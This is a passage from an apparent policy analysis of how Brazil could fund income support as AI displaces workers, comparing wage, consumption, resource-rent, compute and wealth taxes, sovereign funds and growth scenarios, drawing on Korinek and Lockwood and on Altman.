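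The fourth case includes Brazilian taxes on imported AI. Brazil charges a 15% withholding tax and a separate 10% levy on many payments for foreign technical services, and the example applies both in full. But a powerful supplier may raise its price to cover them, and the amount due depends on how the tax authority classifies the service. The turnover case is common because most small and medium-sized Brazilian companies pay tax on a share of their sales. Cutting costs does not change their tax bills.

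In the better cases, existing taxes could replace the lost contributions, but even then they would not also cover half the clerk's wage, R$2,432 a month.

### Korinek and Lockwood on taxing an automated economy

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the general problem. It divides the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

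Their model divides output Y between capital, which receives a share α, and labour, which receives 1 − α. A tax at rate τ on wages therefore raises:

revenue = τ × (1 − α) × Y

If labour's share of output falls from 60% to 30%, a 25% wage tax raises 7.5% of output instead of 15%. As labour's share approaches zero, so does the share of output that any wage tax can raise.

Korinek and Lockwood conclude that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue in the first stage. A constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as taxing both wages and existing wealth at c/(1 + c). Brazil's expected rate of 28% would equal a tax of about 22% on each. Wealthy people pay the tax when they spend, and it doesn't discourage saving because it applies equally to spending now and later. It still raises revenue when wages disappear, as long as people still buy things.

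This suits Brazil in one way, because a reform beginning in 2027 will gradually replace several old consumption taxes with a value-added tax that also covers digital services bought from abroad. Poor families on the Cadastro Único are due to get back some of the tax they pay.

But in the model, residents and the government own all the capital. If the owners of AI companies live in California, they do most of their spending there, and a Brazilian consumption tax reaches only the Brazilians who buy from them. The part of the tax that works like a levy on wealth then misses much of the wealth that AI creates. Brazil would be supporting displaced workers by taxing its own consumers, some of whom have also been displaced.

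### Other taxes and shared ownership

Korinek and Lockwood divide profits into the normal return, which is the minimum investors need in order to invest, and rents, which are any returns above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, while taxing rents does not. In practice, tax authorities struggle to tell the two apart, because a high profit can also be the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

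Brazil can tax the rents from its land, minerals, oil and radio spectrum whoever owns the AI, because these resources can't leave the country. Demand for them could also grow in a richer world. Brazil's rural land tax raises only a few billion reais a year, despite the size of its farm sector. A higher tax would do little damage to production, though landowners have strong support in Congress.

Taxes aimed directly at AI are less promising for now. Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies often charge for, makes sense only when the final consumer pays it, as with any other consumption tax. If businesses paid it, it would raise the cost of everything they made with AI. Taxes on computing power or robots would discourage investment in the first stage, and Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve them for the second. Korinek and Stiglitz see one benefit in using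 them earlier, since they push companies towards technology that complements workers.

A tax on computing power in Brazil could also lead companies to put their data centres elsewhere. Bahia Notícias reports that Lula has signed a law with incentives for building them in Brazil.

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood compare autonomous AI to a stock that society can harvest now or leave to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. This tax would raise huge revenue for a country that hosted such systems, but the model doesn't include any sharing of that revenue with countries that don't host them.

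Public ownership could get around that problem, because a Brazilian fund can buy shares in foreign AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such funds partly as insurance, since the shares should do best if AI destroys most wage income. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, paying every resident R$218 a month would require a fund of R$13.9 trillion, almost a year's GDP. Adding 5 million families to Bolsa Família would require R$1.2 trillion. With a deficit of 7.7% of GDP, the government would have to borrow to buy the shares, and it would lose money if they earned less than the interest on the debt.

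International agreements could give Brazil a share without that gamble, but progress has been slow. Brazil now tops up the tax on large multinationals to 15%, in line with a global agreement, but only on profits they book in Brazil. A companion plan would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest companies that sell there, but it stalled because it needed American ratification. When Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed an annual minimum tax of 2% on billionaires' wealth, which he estimated would raise $200–250 billion worldwide. Split equally among everyone on Earth, that would be about $30 per person a year.

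Some companies might share their gains voluntarily through windfall clauses, which are promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Brazil should not rely on them in its budget, since it would have no say in who benefited.

### Could AI growth pay for a universal payment?

Optimists expect growth to make all these sums look small. Sam Altman made this case in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), which proposed an annual 2.5% tax on the value of large American companies and private land. He estimated that within a decade the tax could fund payments of about $13,500 a year to every American adult.

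Growth helps if the payment rises only with prices. Once the economy was 3.1 times as large, the R$218 payment would cost the same share of GDP as Bolsa Família does now. With an unchanged population, reaching that size would take 46 years at the 2.5% annual growth the budget assumes, or 12 years at 10%. If AI instead gave GDP a one-off 10% boost and federal taxes stayed the same share of GDP, revenue would rise by R$321 billion. About R$260 billion would remain after the usual transfers to states and municipalities, enough to cover more than three-quarters of the R$337 billion net cost.

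These calculations are much less reassuring if the payment has to keep up with average incomes, because the cost of a payment that grows with GDP never falls as a share of GDP. People judge poverty partly by how others live, so a payment fixed in 2027 prices would look very meagre in an economy three times as rich.

The other weakness is that the growth may take place outside the country that has to fund the payments. Altman's plan taxes American companies for the benefit of Americans. When a Brazilian bank replaces its clerks with an American AI service, the clerks' wages drop out of Brazil's GDP, and the fee counts as an import. Brazil's economy grows only if the bank earns more profit, its customers get more for their money, or the clerks find other productive work. Korinek and Stiglitz's warning about developing countries therefore applies to public budgets as well as wages. Brazil could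 need larger transfers while the new income that might fund them went mostly to the United States and China.

Importing AI still has benefits. Competition between suppliers, including those that give their models away, could make AI so cheap that most of the gains go to the people and companies using it. Brazil could then tax the gains made there, provided its tax system could reach profits in firms that now pay tax on turnover. Lower prices would also let any payment buy more. But poor families spend most of their money on food and housing, and AI will probably lower those prices more slowly than the prices of legal advice or translation.
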